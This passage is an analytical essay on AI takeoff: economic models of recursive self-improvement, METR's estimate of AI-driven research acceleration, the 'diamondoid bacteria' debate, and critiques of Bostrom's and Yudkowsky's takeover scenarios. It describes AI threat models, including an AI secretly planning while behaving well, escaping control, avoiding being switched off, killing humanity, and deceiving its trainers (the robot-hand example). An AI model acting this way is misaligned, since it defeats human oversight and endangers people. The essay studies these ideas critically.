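Chollet and Yudkowsky agreed that AI could help improve AI, but disagreed about whether each improvement would speed up or delay the next. Economists have a simple model for that question.

Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that nobody adds any hardware. When A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research. Doubling research effort multiplies the improvement per month by 2^r, where r is the return to research effort. This factor is about 2.3 at r = 1.2 and 1.6 at r = 0.7. But doubling A again requires twice as much improvement as before, because A is already twice as large. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long as the last, and A grows at a proportional rate of A^(r−1).

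If the first doubling takes 12 months, the model gives these results:

| Return r | Second doubling | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 14.8 months | 30 years |
| 0 | 24 months | 1,023 years |

The last row is Chollet's straight line. At r = 0, extra research effort makes no difference to the pace, which seems to be what he meant when he wrote that brains were never a bottleneck. Above r = 1, progress accelerates without outside help, but takeoff can still be gradual. At r = 1.2, a thousandfold improvement takes nearly six years. A fast takeoff requires a much higher return or a much shorter first doubling. If the first doubling took one month instead of twelve, the same gain at r = 1.2 would take less than six months.

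Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a more general version of this model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Like Chalmers, they find that Good's intelligence explosion need not follow, even if AI takes over all the research.

### What the model leaves out

At r = 1.2, A becomes infinite in less than eight years. As with Bostrom's curve, physical limits would prevent this, so r has to fall at some point. It may fall early, because some parts of AI software have little room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the short programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If kernels already use half the chip's capacity, better code can at most double their speed. Other parts have improved by far more. The computing needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

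Amdahl's law applies here too, because the parts of the work that AI cannot speed up limit the overall speedup. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and is then limited by the parts AI has not improved. They add that AI might improve faster and faster at optimising its own code, where a computer can check the results, but more slowly at most other jobs.

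Computing power is the most debated limit, and critics of the scenario AI 2027 also raised it. AI researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips, whose supply is fixed in the model. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) explain that the outcome depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. If a team with more researchers needs fewer or smaller experiments, the loop can continue. If every new idea needs a large experiment, extra AI researchers will soon be waiting for chips and the loop will die out. Whitfill and Wu tried to determine which is the case by examining how AI companies divided their resources as the relative prices of researchers and computing changed. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

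Each cycle of self-improvement also takes time. In the model, doublings can become arbitrarily short, but a new AI system cannot help with research until someone has trained it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the length of a cycle the generation time and shows that growth can head for infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time rapidly shrinks towards zero. This makes the most extreme form of intelligence explosion harder to achieve than economists' models suggest. Ord also finds intermediate outcomes in which growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, though the difference might not matter much to people living through it.

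### Estimates of the return to research

Researchers can estimate r from past data by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson did this in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They concluded that r might well be above 1, in which case AI that can do all AI research could set off an explosion on existing hardware. They relied largely on estimates that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho had collected in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024).

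That is a narrow basis for such a large conclusion. The estimates cover computer vision, the efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The reinforcement learning data span only four years and the computer vision data ten. According to the survey, every method of making these estimates has serious flaws. All four subjects are also much narrower than the general ability an AI researcher needs.

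Another difficulty with the data is that the number of researchers is a poor measure of research effort. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses figures for AI laboratories in which software efficiency roughly triples each year, while staff grow about 2.3-fold and computing for research about 3.7-fold. If researchers are the only input, these growth rates give an r of about 1.3, and progress accelerates. If computing counts for two thirds of the effort, r falls just below 1. With the hardware fixed, only the remaining third of the effort can grow, and the effective return drops to about 0.3. The same history can therefore be consistent with an explosion or a rapid slowdown, depending on the share of effort assigned to computing, which nobody has tested well. The essay proposes experiments to settle this, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets.

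Cunningham and colleagues tried a different calculation using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimated that the loop would sustain itself if each one-point gain made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, but this relies on engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, which are easy to get wrong. A 9 percent gain is about 60 percent of what the loop would need, though the loop seems to be getting stronger.

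Naam, who links to this model in his September 2026 article, is much more pessimistic about the loop and estimates that it is five to ten times too weak. He argues that each step forward needs exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to keep progress from slowing. He also thinks benchmark scores make progress look more useful than it is, and reports seeing no runaway acceleration. He still predicts very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be the next to do so.

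The gap between 10 and 60 percent is wide for two estimates connected with the same model. The companies privately hold much of the information needed for such estimates. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much computing power laboratories use to run AI for their own research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Less than six weeks after Naam's article, METR, an outside organisation that tests AI systems, published a study based on some of that private information. It had spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. Salvaggio described the study as commissioned by Anthropic, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR received no payment, only free use of Anthropic's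 models for the work.

The conclusion was that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

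METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot check the most important part of the assessment. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the missing parts include METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and saw only the public version.

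If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up researchers' work far more than twofold. Cotra reasons that progress comes from better methods and more computing, so if AI improves only the methods, they must advance two to three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in methods is only the square root of the speed-up in work, so the work must go four to nine times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

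If a tenfold speed-up in research work only doubles the pace of progress, friction is severe. But the same calculation contradicts the idea that human thinking was never a bottleneck, since AI that took over part of it made a large difference. By the square-root rule, researchers who worked a thousand times faster would improve their methods about 32 times as fast, at least at first, compared with the fifty times that Yudkowsky guessed in 2017.

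METR's finding conflicts, at least for Anthropic, with Naam's impression that progress was not accelerating, but it does not refute his estimate of the loop's strength. A company can double its pace when AI first becomes useful, then stay at that pace or slow down again as the remaining problems get harder. Anthropic was also adding chips and staff, whereas a self-sustaining loop has to accelerate without such additions. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that a naive extrapolation put full RSI less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could still appear.

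Salvaggio objected that the study relied heavily on benchmarks whose answers a computer can check, while research also involves deciding which questions to ask. In an experiment from the summer of 2026, AI agents worked on questions taken from unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, and those researchers graded the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment but did badly at choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question and abandoning a failed approach. The result applies to the agents of mid-2026 and suggests where the next bottleneck might be. It does not contradict METR, which restricted its claim to well-specified tasks.

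### Chollet's premises since 2017

Several of Chollet's statements have aged badly. He correctly described the AIs of 2017 as extremely specialised, but treated this as evidence about intelligence in general. A single language model can now translate, write software and answer exam questions in most subjects. His claim that brains were not a bottleneck in designing AI is hard to reconcile with METR's assessment, unless METR is badly wrong about the cause of the acceleration. His description of progress as linear does not fit AI software either. Efficiency rose 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, although companies achieved this with fast-growing staff and computing budgets, as one would expect from the friction argument.

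Chollet's premise about civilisation has held up better. Language models acquired their abilities from a vast amount of human writing, and they improve AI within organisations that also have human researchers, data centres and investors. No program has designed a better one on its own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that AI cannot yet develop its own successor without people, and may never do so. But Chollet expected civilisation to keep improving itself at the same roughly linear pace once AI was contributing, and as far as METR could tell, the pace at Anthropic had doubled in a year.

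## The diamondoid bacteria example

Ng, Brooks, Walsh and Chollet mostly argued about whether AI would improve itself and how soon. The classic scenario also includes a decisive technology, and the most notorious example is Yudkowsky's "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everyone. Yudkowsky offered them as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. Some readers took the phrase for established science, and at least one prominent critic cited it as a reason to dismiss AI risk.

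### Drexler's nanotechnology

The idea of such machines comes from Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described tiny "assemblers" that would bond atoms into almost any stable pattern. In a later technical book, *Nanosystems*, he worked out the physics of factories in which microscopic devices guide reactive molecules into place. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), a review by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, lists some of his figures. Such a factory would make a one-kilogram object in less than 10,000 seconds (under three hours) and could double its own machinery in the same time. At that rate, one factory could become about 400 in a day, as long as energy and raw materials lasted. Nanotechnology suits the classic scenario well because an AI in control of such a factory would soon need nothing from human industry.

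Scientists never agreed on whether any of this would work. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued against Drexler in print, and Britain's Royal Society reported finding no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. A report from the US National Academy of Sciences found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or accurately such systems would work. The experts GiveWell interviewed generally found some form of the technology plausible in principle, though one of them, the University of Nottingham physicist Philip Moriarty, thought it would work only with a limited range of materials.

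Drexler also told GiveWell that runaway self-copying machines could not arise by accident because someone would have to design them deliberately, as an AI does in Yudkowsky's story.

### The lower-bound argument

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a long list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would kill everyone. In the second item, he claims that a sufficiently intelligent system with some way of influencing the world would not find it hard to gain overwhelming power without depending on human infrastructure. His "concrete example" is nanotechnology. The AI gets unwitting people to make its first components, uses those to build better machinery, and eventually produces diamondoid bacteria that strike everywhere at once. He had told much the same story about a decade earlier, without the bacteria.

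Yudkowsky called this his "lower-bound model". A lower bound is a value that some quantity can't fall below. If a club player can find a winning move in a chess position, a grandmaster can win from there too, perhaps with a different and better move. Nobody needs to know which move the grandmaster will choose. The argument about AI has the same form:

- Physics allows machines of this kind, and they would be enough to defeat humanity.
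- A superintelligence could design and build them, unless it found something better.
- A superintelligence could therefore defeat humanity.

On this reasoning, it doesn't matter if diamondoid bacteria turn out to be a poor choice of weapon, because the AI would choose another. Yudkowsky also doesn't have to know how to build them, only to show that they are physically possible and that a much more intelligent mind could work out the rest.

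The second step is the hardest to defend. The grandmaster can play the club player's move at once, but an AI would have to build the first nanofactory with whatever tools it could get. A proof that physics permits a machine is therefore little help in estimating how long it would take to build. Yudkowsky's phrase "physically attainable lower bounds" combines the questions of whether a machine is possible and how soon it could be built.

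Yudkowsky did have one piece of evidence for the second step. Critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out the shapes proteins fold into. In the version of *AGI Ruin* on MIRI's website, he remarks that people ask this less often since AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts those shapes very well. AlphaFold 2 is a good example of AI removing an obstacle that had looked severe. But it learned from a public database of protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and nobody has comparable data on diamondoid machinery.

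Nanotechnology also comes up elsewhere in the list. Yudkowsky argues, for instance, that developers could not train an AI to build nanotechnology by letting it fail a million times, since each failure would do too much harm. They would have to train it on easier, safer tasks and hope that its good behaviour carried over. A reader who sees nanotechnology mentioned repeatedly could easily conclude that the whole case depends on it.

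### The search for diamondoid bacteria

In September 2023, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal tried to find out what diamondoid bacteria were. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal (2023) reported that Google Scholar had no matches for the phrase. The few matches elsewhere on the web led back to Yudkowsky, who seems to have used it first in a tweet in September 2021. The physicist guessed that Yudkowsky had taken poetic licence to make nanobots seem more real.

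Researchers had, however, worked on a related idea called diamondoid mechanosynthesis. Chemists normally make molecules by letting the ingredients collide at random in a liquid or gas. In mechanosynthesis, a tool would push each piece exactly into place. The Nanofactory Collaboration, whose leading members were Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, began work on this in the early 2000s. Its members planned to demonstrate the method, build complex structures with it and run many tools in parallel, all by 2023. They hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

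As far as titotal could tell, all the group's publications were theoretical or computational. One of them simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool that small cannot grip the atoms, so it has to bond to them chemically and then break the bond. Titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the foundation and then ripping your hand away. In the simulation, the carbon atoms tended to come away with the tool. A tool with germanium in its tip failed four times out of five, and one with silicon failed every time. Two tools could also fuse if they touched. A later paper reported that the germanium tool worked every time in a more advanced simulation, which titotal found hard to believe.

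Only one team did experiments, and Moriarty led it. He had criticised Drexler's kind of nanotechnology in a debate in 2004, but he approved of the attempt to test it. To know whether a pair of atoms has landed in the right place, an experimenter has to see the individual atoms of the surface. After ten months of work on diamond, the team had only a few poor images, and it switched to silicon. Part of the trouble was repairing the tip of the microscope's probe. Researchers can restore a damaged tip by pushing it gently into a silicon surface, but diamond is too hard for that, so they have to repair the tip on a piece of metal and then bring it back. The team did better on silicon, where it used a probe to operate a tiny mechanical switch. By about 2013, research on diamond mechanosynthesis had almost stopped.

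Moriarty said that "we are a long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario. IBM researchers had arranged single xenon atoms into the company's initials 33 years earlier, but nobody had yet used a scanning probe to assemble even a crude three-dimensional structure. The physicist who wrote the post guessed that molecular nanotechnology would take at least another 60 years at the current rate of research, if it ever arrived. Its supporters had been too optimistic before, including Yudkowsky, who in 1999 expected it by 2010.

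These findings largely dispel the impression that diamondoid bacteria were a known technology that only needed to be built. They are weaker evidence about what is possible in the long run, because one small team had tried one material for less than a year, with far less money than its members wanted. The post describes the work as honest research that failed, as most ambitious research does, and praises advances in other kinds of nanotechnology, especially those that use DNA.

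### What a million superintelligences could do

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who then worked at OpenAI and later led the AI 2027 project, replied in the comments almost at once. He accepted that human scientists would probably not develop the technology in his lifetime. The question that interested him was whether a million superintelligences could do it within a few years. He and titotal then exchanged estimates:

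| Question | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| Is a self-copying diamondoid nanofactory possible in principle? | About 80% | 0–10% |
| Is something self-copying and more impressive than existing microbes possible, in any material? | About 95% | Over 95%, but perhaps not much more impressive |
| Could a million superintelligences build a nanofactory in a few years? | About 50%, with 5% for diamondoid | Probably not |

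Kokotajlo admitted that he had made up his 50 percent figure, and said that titotal's numbers looked no better founded. Both thought that superintelligences would have plenty of clever ideas, but they disagreed about how long the experiments would take.

According to titotal, an AI trying to build nanotechnology in secret would either have to rely on people in laboratories, which would limit it to human speed, or wait for people to build it an automated laboratory, which would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo answered that people could do the AI's physical work without slowing down its thinking, and that an automated laboratory might take only a year or two. He was imagining a million superintelligences served by an obedient nation, with no need for secrecy. In response, titotal objected that superintelligences with different goals might betray one another, and that somebody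 in the nation would warn the rest of the world.

The history of the Nanofactory Collaboration supports titotal here. Moriarty's team discovered the problem with the microscope tip by trying to use one, after years of calculation had failed to reveal it. Better theorists might have predicted the problem, and a superintelligence would be a much better theorist. But the equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve exactly for anything but very small systems, so even the best simulations use approximations that someone has to check against experiments. The faster research that METR measured at Anthropic in 2026 took place on computers, so it is little evidence of how quickly AI could do chemistry in a laboratory.

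Kokotajlo also argued from history that titotal's reasoning, applied in 1600, would have ruled out cars, aircraft and thinking machines, because the engineers of the day had no idea how to build them. The reply was that anyone who had said those inventions were at least a hundred years away would have been right. Kokotajlo thought that a person reasoning this way would have said five thousand years, by assuming that progress would stay as slow as it had been. He pointed out that the world economy took about 600 years to double back then and takes about 20 now.

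By the end, the two men's positions were closer than the table suggests. Kokotajlo agreed that the problem was extremely hard and said he had never claimed that AI would develop nanotechnology before taking over the world. That limits how much his estimate supports Yudkowsky, who used nanotechnology as an example of how the takeover would happen. If an AI needs control of an entire nation before it can build a nanofactory, it must have gained that control in some other way.

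Another commenter, Muireall, pointed out that someone who replaces diamondoid with "any material" makes a nanomachine more likely to be possible, but can no longer rely on the calculations in *Nanosystems* to show how powerful it would be. Drexler chose very stiff materials because stiff parts stay where a machine puts them. Machines made of softer materials jiggle, make mistakes and need constant repair, much as living cells do.

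### "Covalently bonded" bacteria

Yudkowsky joined the discussion on November 8, 2023. He wrote that he broadly endorsed "this reply", which, judging by its place in the thread, was Kokotajlo's first comment. He kept his claim about the bacteria but said he now mostly called them "covalently bonded", because "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of a known way to assemble diamond atom by atom.

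The new term did not satisfy titotal either. Covalent bonds, in which two atoms share electrons, hold together most of the molecules in living things. Ordinary bacteria are therefore full of them, and titotal complained that a reader who looked up the new phrase would find nothing useful. Kokotajlo suggested "some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing", which titotal considered a great improvement because it described what Yudkowsky believed without borrowing a scientific term.

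The argument continued under a second post by the same physicist, *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*. Yudkowsky explained there that he was talking about weak points. A frame of steel beams joined with Scotch tape is only as strong as the tape. Proteins contain strong bonds, but much weaker forces, which he compared to static cling, hold them in their folded shapes. He thought an engineer could do better because evolution works by small changes, each of which must be useful on its own. It has rarely invented the freely rotating wheel, for example, because a wheel and its bearing are useless without each other.

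This is a reasonable argument that evolution has not found the best possible designs, but Yudkowsky overstated the chemistry. In a comment collected in *All of EliezerYudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, he withdrew the claim that biology "sticks to ionic bonds and static cling", because lignin, which makes wood strong, is an exception. Other readers told him that diamond is brittle. *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, a reply on the same forum, notes that some protein-based materials withstand impacts better than a large diamond crystal. A physicist in the comments estimated that the best carbon composites would beat bone and spider silk by less than a factor of ten. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not expected a sudden blow to break a diamond rod before a bone one.

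By this stage, people who had started with the question of whether AI might kill everyone were debating the toughness of bones.

### How a replaceable example can do damage

A bad example should do little harm to Yudkowsky's lower-bound argument, because he claims that at least one way to defeat humanity exists, and ruling out one candidate leaves all the others. Kokotajlo said that Yudkowsky's wrong guess about how to make nanotechnology was "very little evidence" about what superintelligences could do, just as people in the nineteenth century could have foreseen aircraft without knowing how to build them.

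But readers also use an example to judge the person who gives it. Most people can't check a claim about how a neural network smarter than its makers will behave, but anyone can look up a phrase. Suppose a reader thinks a writer is equally likely to be careful or careless. If one in ten of a careful writer's scientific examples fails such a check, and five in ten of a careless writer's do, then a single failure lowers the chance that this writer is careful from one half to one sixth. The reader then has good reason to trust the writer less about everything else, including the parts of the argument that don't involve nanotechnology.

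Something like this happened in the comments on the 2023 post. A reader called Marcel D had "long loathed" the term after realising that Yudkowsky had made it up. Jessica Wen, who had studied materials science, asked for similar investigations of other ways in which AI might cause disaster soon. She wrote that she would be surprised if this were the only such threat that engineering problems made very unlikely in practice. Kokotajlo told her that she was drawing the wrong conclusion. Logically he had a point, but it is sensible to examine someone's other examples more closely after the first one has failed.

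The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of effective altruism (a movement that has funded much work on AI risk), went further. According to titotal, Torres called diamondoid bacteria "patently ridiculous" and cited the term as a reason to dismiss AI risk. That treats an illustration as the whole case for AI risk. The physicist Michael Nielsen describes a broader version of this mistake in *ASI existential risk* (2025). Nielsen argues that many people find it implausible that a superintelligence would escape control, and wrongly conclude that it poses no threat to human survival. Nielsen thinks the more basic danger is the power such systems would give to whoever used them.

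An outlandish example can also weaken the effect of an argument on people who accept it. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalled that he used to picture the danger by trying to imagine nanobots, and wasn't good at it. One night he asked a colleague how an AI would kill people, and the colleague said "whirling knives". Carlsmith put diamondoid bacteria in the same category and wrote that, for him, AI risk had a lot of the "unreality" of futurism. He understood the concepts but "wasn't viscerally worried". He did not say that diamondoid bacteria were impossible, or that the phrase had made him doubt Yudkowsky. His probability estimate in a survey would not have shown the effect he described.

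Several commenters asked why Yudkowsky did not use another example, such as a pandemic. He answered that an AI needs its own factories before it can safely kill the people who keep its computers running, and a pandemic does not supply any. He also worried that people would think of film plots in which humans defeat the disease and hunt down the AI. Nanotechnology is therefore harder to replace with another example than the lower-bound argument implies. Any overwhelming weapon would support the claim that an AI could defeat humanity, but a scenario in which everyone dies suddenly, without warning, and the AI carries on also requires something that can quickly replace human industry.

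One commenter had tried both nanotechnology and pandemic scenarios on fewer than ten people who were sceptical of nanotechnology, and thought they found a pandemic more convincing and "less sci-fi". Nanotechnology was no longer Yudkowsky's main example by 2025, when he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Machine learning researchers on nanotechnology

Most documented reactions to diamondoid bacteria come from physicists, philosophers and people who write on internet forums. Machine learning researchers have said very little about nanotechnology in particular. Kokotajlo worked at a frontier lab, but as a forecaster rather than a machine learning researcher.

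The clearest exception is Paul Christiano, who had led research on aligning language models at OpenAI. Two weeks after *AGI Ruin* appeared, Christiano (2022) published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which lists 19 points of agreement followed by a longer series of disagreements. He objected to the order of events in Yudkowsky's scenario, but did not question whether physics permits nanotechnology. By the time an AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, he wrote, other AI systems would already have killed people "in more boring ways" or transformed human research. He said the "cinematic universe" of Yudkowsky's stories did not seem coherent.

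Christiano based this partly on how developers train neural networks. Training repeatedly adjusts a network towards whatever scores well, so if developers reward impressive results, it will select against systems that hide their abilities until they can strike. An AI that could invent molecular nanotechnology would therefore have predecessors that had openly done something slightly less impressive. He also expected early systems to learn small tasks with quick feedback and then combine them in large projects alongside people, so developers would not have to let an AI fail a million times at building nanotechnology, as Yudkowsky had supposed they would.

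Christiano knows the technology, and his objections explain why the story might sound wrong to a machine learning researcher who has no opinion about diamondoid bacteria. But he was not a typical researcher. He already thought that powerful AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup, and Yudkowsky's examples had not put him off the subject. Researchers who stopped listening when they heard about diamondoid bacteria would have had little reason to write about it, so the lack of written accounts doesn't show how many did.

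Christiano shared Yudkowsky's complaint that people who consider AI accidents tend to turn to risks they find "more realistic and less sci fi". He thought those risks were much less likely to threaten human survival, and sometimes less plausible, than the scenarios that sounded like science fiction.

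## Two books about one system taking over

In 2014 Nick Bostrom argued at length in *Superintelligence* that a single AI system could take over. At that time, neural networks could label photographs and play simple video games. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, told a new version of the story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, when hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots. AI researchers raised much the same objection to both books, arguing that one system would probably not leap so far ahead of everything else.

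### How Bostrom's system pulls ahead

Bostrom called the lead a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough technological and other advantages to dominate the world completely. His argument for expecting one depends on how fast the system improves. He described the growth of a system's intelligence as the effort put into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it further. At first people supply most of the effort, but at a point he called the crossover, the system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else does. If the remaining improvement takes days, a project that is a few months ahead can finish before its nearest rival starts, but if it takes decades, rivals have time to catch up or steal the method.

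Bostrom then asked what the winning system could do. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for an online reading group, lists the six "superpowers" he considered: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. A system has one of these only if it far exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation in that area. It would not need all six at first, because a system good enough at AI research could give itself the others.

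Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. First, researchers build a seed AI, which becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. It then takes over most of that work and sets off an intelligence explosion. Next, it secretly makes a long-term plan while behaving well, and escapes human control if it has to. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing everyone to remove any opposition.

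This sequence is an illustration, as is the AI that turns the galaxy into paperclips because someone told it to make them. Nanotechnology is one of the tools an AI might use in the last phase of the sequence. Bostrom's argument rests on broader claims, which a reader can accept without accepting the paperclip example. He held that a system with any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Neither claim implies that one system will get far ahead of the others, so the case for a takeover also depends on the argument about speed.

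### AI researchers on *Superintelligence*

Stuart Russell was the book's most important supporter among AI researchers. In an endorsement published by the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, he wrote that Bostrom had made a persuasive case that AI's impact was "perhaps the most important issue the human race has ever faced". He did not mention takeoff speed or a single winner. Because an institute chooses which endorsements to publish, Russell's does not show how many of his colleagues agreed. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), thought Russell's later book, *Human Compatible*, mattered partly as proof that top scientists now considered AI safety worth writing books about.

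*Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014) is a much more critical review. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, works on giving programs common sense. He called the first three chapters, on the possible routes to superhuman intelligence, the best survey of the material he had seen, but he thought the rest of the book had serious flaws.

Davis objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity that can grow almost without limit. Bostrom could call this a simplification, but Davis thought the prediction of a fast takeoff depended on it. He was also unimpressed by the idea of getting a superintelligence by running a human-level machine faster, because a machine running at a tenth of the speed could do all the same things in ten times as long. That is true, but the extra time that speed provides may be all someone needs to overtake a rival.

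Davis also doubted that more intelligence always brings more power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans control of the planet. Davis answered that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. Bostrom thought a superintelligence might be to a human what a human is to a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if the difference were more like that between an elephant and a mouse. Davis did not mention that planning also has a limit. In a system as complicated as human society, small errors in a forecast grow quickly, so a planner with vastly more computing power may see only slightly further ahead.

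Davis's most original objection concerned ethics. A machine able to manipulate people would need to understand what they consider moral, and he could not see why it would be hard to make the machine follow that morality. He suggested choosing a group of admirable dead people and telling the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He specified dead people because Bostrom would otherwise predict that the AI would manipulate their preferences. Language models can now describe how a given person would judge an action, which supports half of Davis's argument, but developers still have no reliable way to make them act on that judgement in every situation.

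MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replied that several of the claims Davis attacked were stronger than anything Bostrom had written. For example, Bostrom had not said that a generally intelligent machine would be easy to build or that intelligence could be infinite. The reply corrects Davis's exaggerations, but it does not show that a superintelligence could outwit eight billion people, which the takeover scenario requires.

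Davis rejected Bostrom's story, but he had no objection to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence, in the spirit of the Asilomar guidelines on recombinant DNA. He did not expect such rules to affect any real research in the foreseeable future.

Davis and Russell are AI researchers, but neither is a typical machine learning researcher, and few people in machine learning wrote detailed reviews. Reviewers from other fields were often warmer. The astronomer Martin Rees thought the book might give pause to people inclined to dismiss an AI takeover as science fiction. Miles Brundage, who studied AI policy, called it a seminal contribution in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously* and complained that people often misrepresented Bostrom's ideas. *Machine Smart*, in Issues in Science and Technology, traced the subject back to the golems of the Talmud and drew the lesson from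 Bostrom that people had "better be damn careful" about which machines they build.

### Garfinkel on the brain in a box

Ben Garfinkel, a research fellow at Bostrom's institute, became interested in AI because he found *Superintelligence* convincing. By 2020 he had doubts, which he explained to the careers charity 80,000 Hours in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020).

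Garfinkel thought that a large fraction of machine learning researchers who came across the classic arguments reacted badly, though quite a few were concerned. He gave several reasons. Even the people who used the thought experiments agreed that they were unrealistic, and nobody seemed able to describe the danger concretely, as one can with a pandemic. The arguments relied on vague concepts such as "goals" and "intelligence", and they had little to do with the researchers' own work. As he remembered it, Bostrom's chapter on giving an AI values spent about two paragraphs on reinforcement learning, then the main way to train advanced agents.

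He thought these were good reasons to be suspicious, but said they showed no specific mistake in the argument. He didn't blame busy researchers for ignoring it, but thought it irresponsible to publish an article calling the danger imaginary without studying the case for it.

Garfinkel's own main objection was to an assumption behind many versions of the story, including Bostrom's. They assumed that AI would progress for years without changing the world much, producing only narrow tools such as programs that diagnose diseases from images. Then, within perhaps a day or a month, someone would have a system with roughly the abilities of a human brain. Garfinkel called this the "brain in a box" scenario, a phrase he took from Yudkowsky. Writers had argued at length about whether such a system would quickly become superintelligent, but they had said much less about why it would appear so suddenly.

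Garfinkel found it at least as plausible that AI systems would learn more tasks each year and that individual systems would gradually become more general. By the time one system could do everything a person can, it would already be far better than people at most tasks, and many other very capable systems would exist. Or, as Drexler had suggested, specialised systems might go on doing most of the work. Even a system good at science would not automate science all at once. Designing and producing a new computer chip, for example, involves many different tasks, which AI might take over one at a time.

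On this view, people would see smaller versions of the dangerous failures first. Garfinkel mentioned a simulated robot hand that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to touch the object. His interviewer, Howie Lempel, objected that a superintelligent AI would know better than to give such warnings. Garfinkel replied that if training tends to produce deception, less competent systems would probably try to deceive people first and be caught. Catching them helps only if developers respond by removing the tendency to deceive. If developers merely train the system until they stop catching it, the early failures could leave them with a false sense of security.

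### Whether a short lead is enough

Kokotajlo, the forecaster who later debated nanotechnology with titotal, argued in 2019 that even if AI develops gradually, one project could still take over if events move fast enough. He supposed that AI would cause something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. He thought a country with a 30-year technological lead over everyone else could probably have conquered the world during or after the original Industrial Revolution. At the faster speed, a lead of only 0.3 to 3 years would give the same advantage. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology today, and a company that kept its discoveries secret might hold on to one.

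Kokotajlo later withdrew this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a company has secret discoveries that its rivals would need three years to make. If everyone starts innovating ten times as fast, the rivals need less than four months. The company's lead in ideas is the same, but its lead in time has shrunk by nine tenths.

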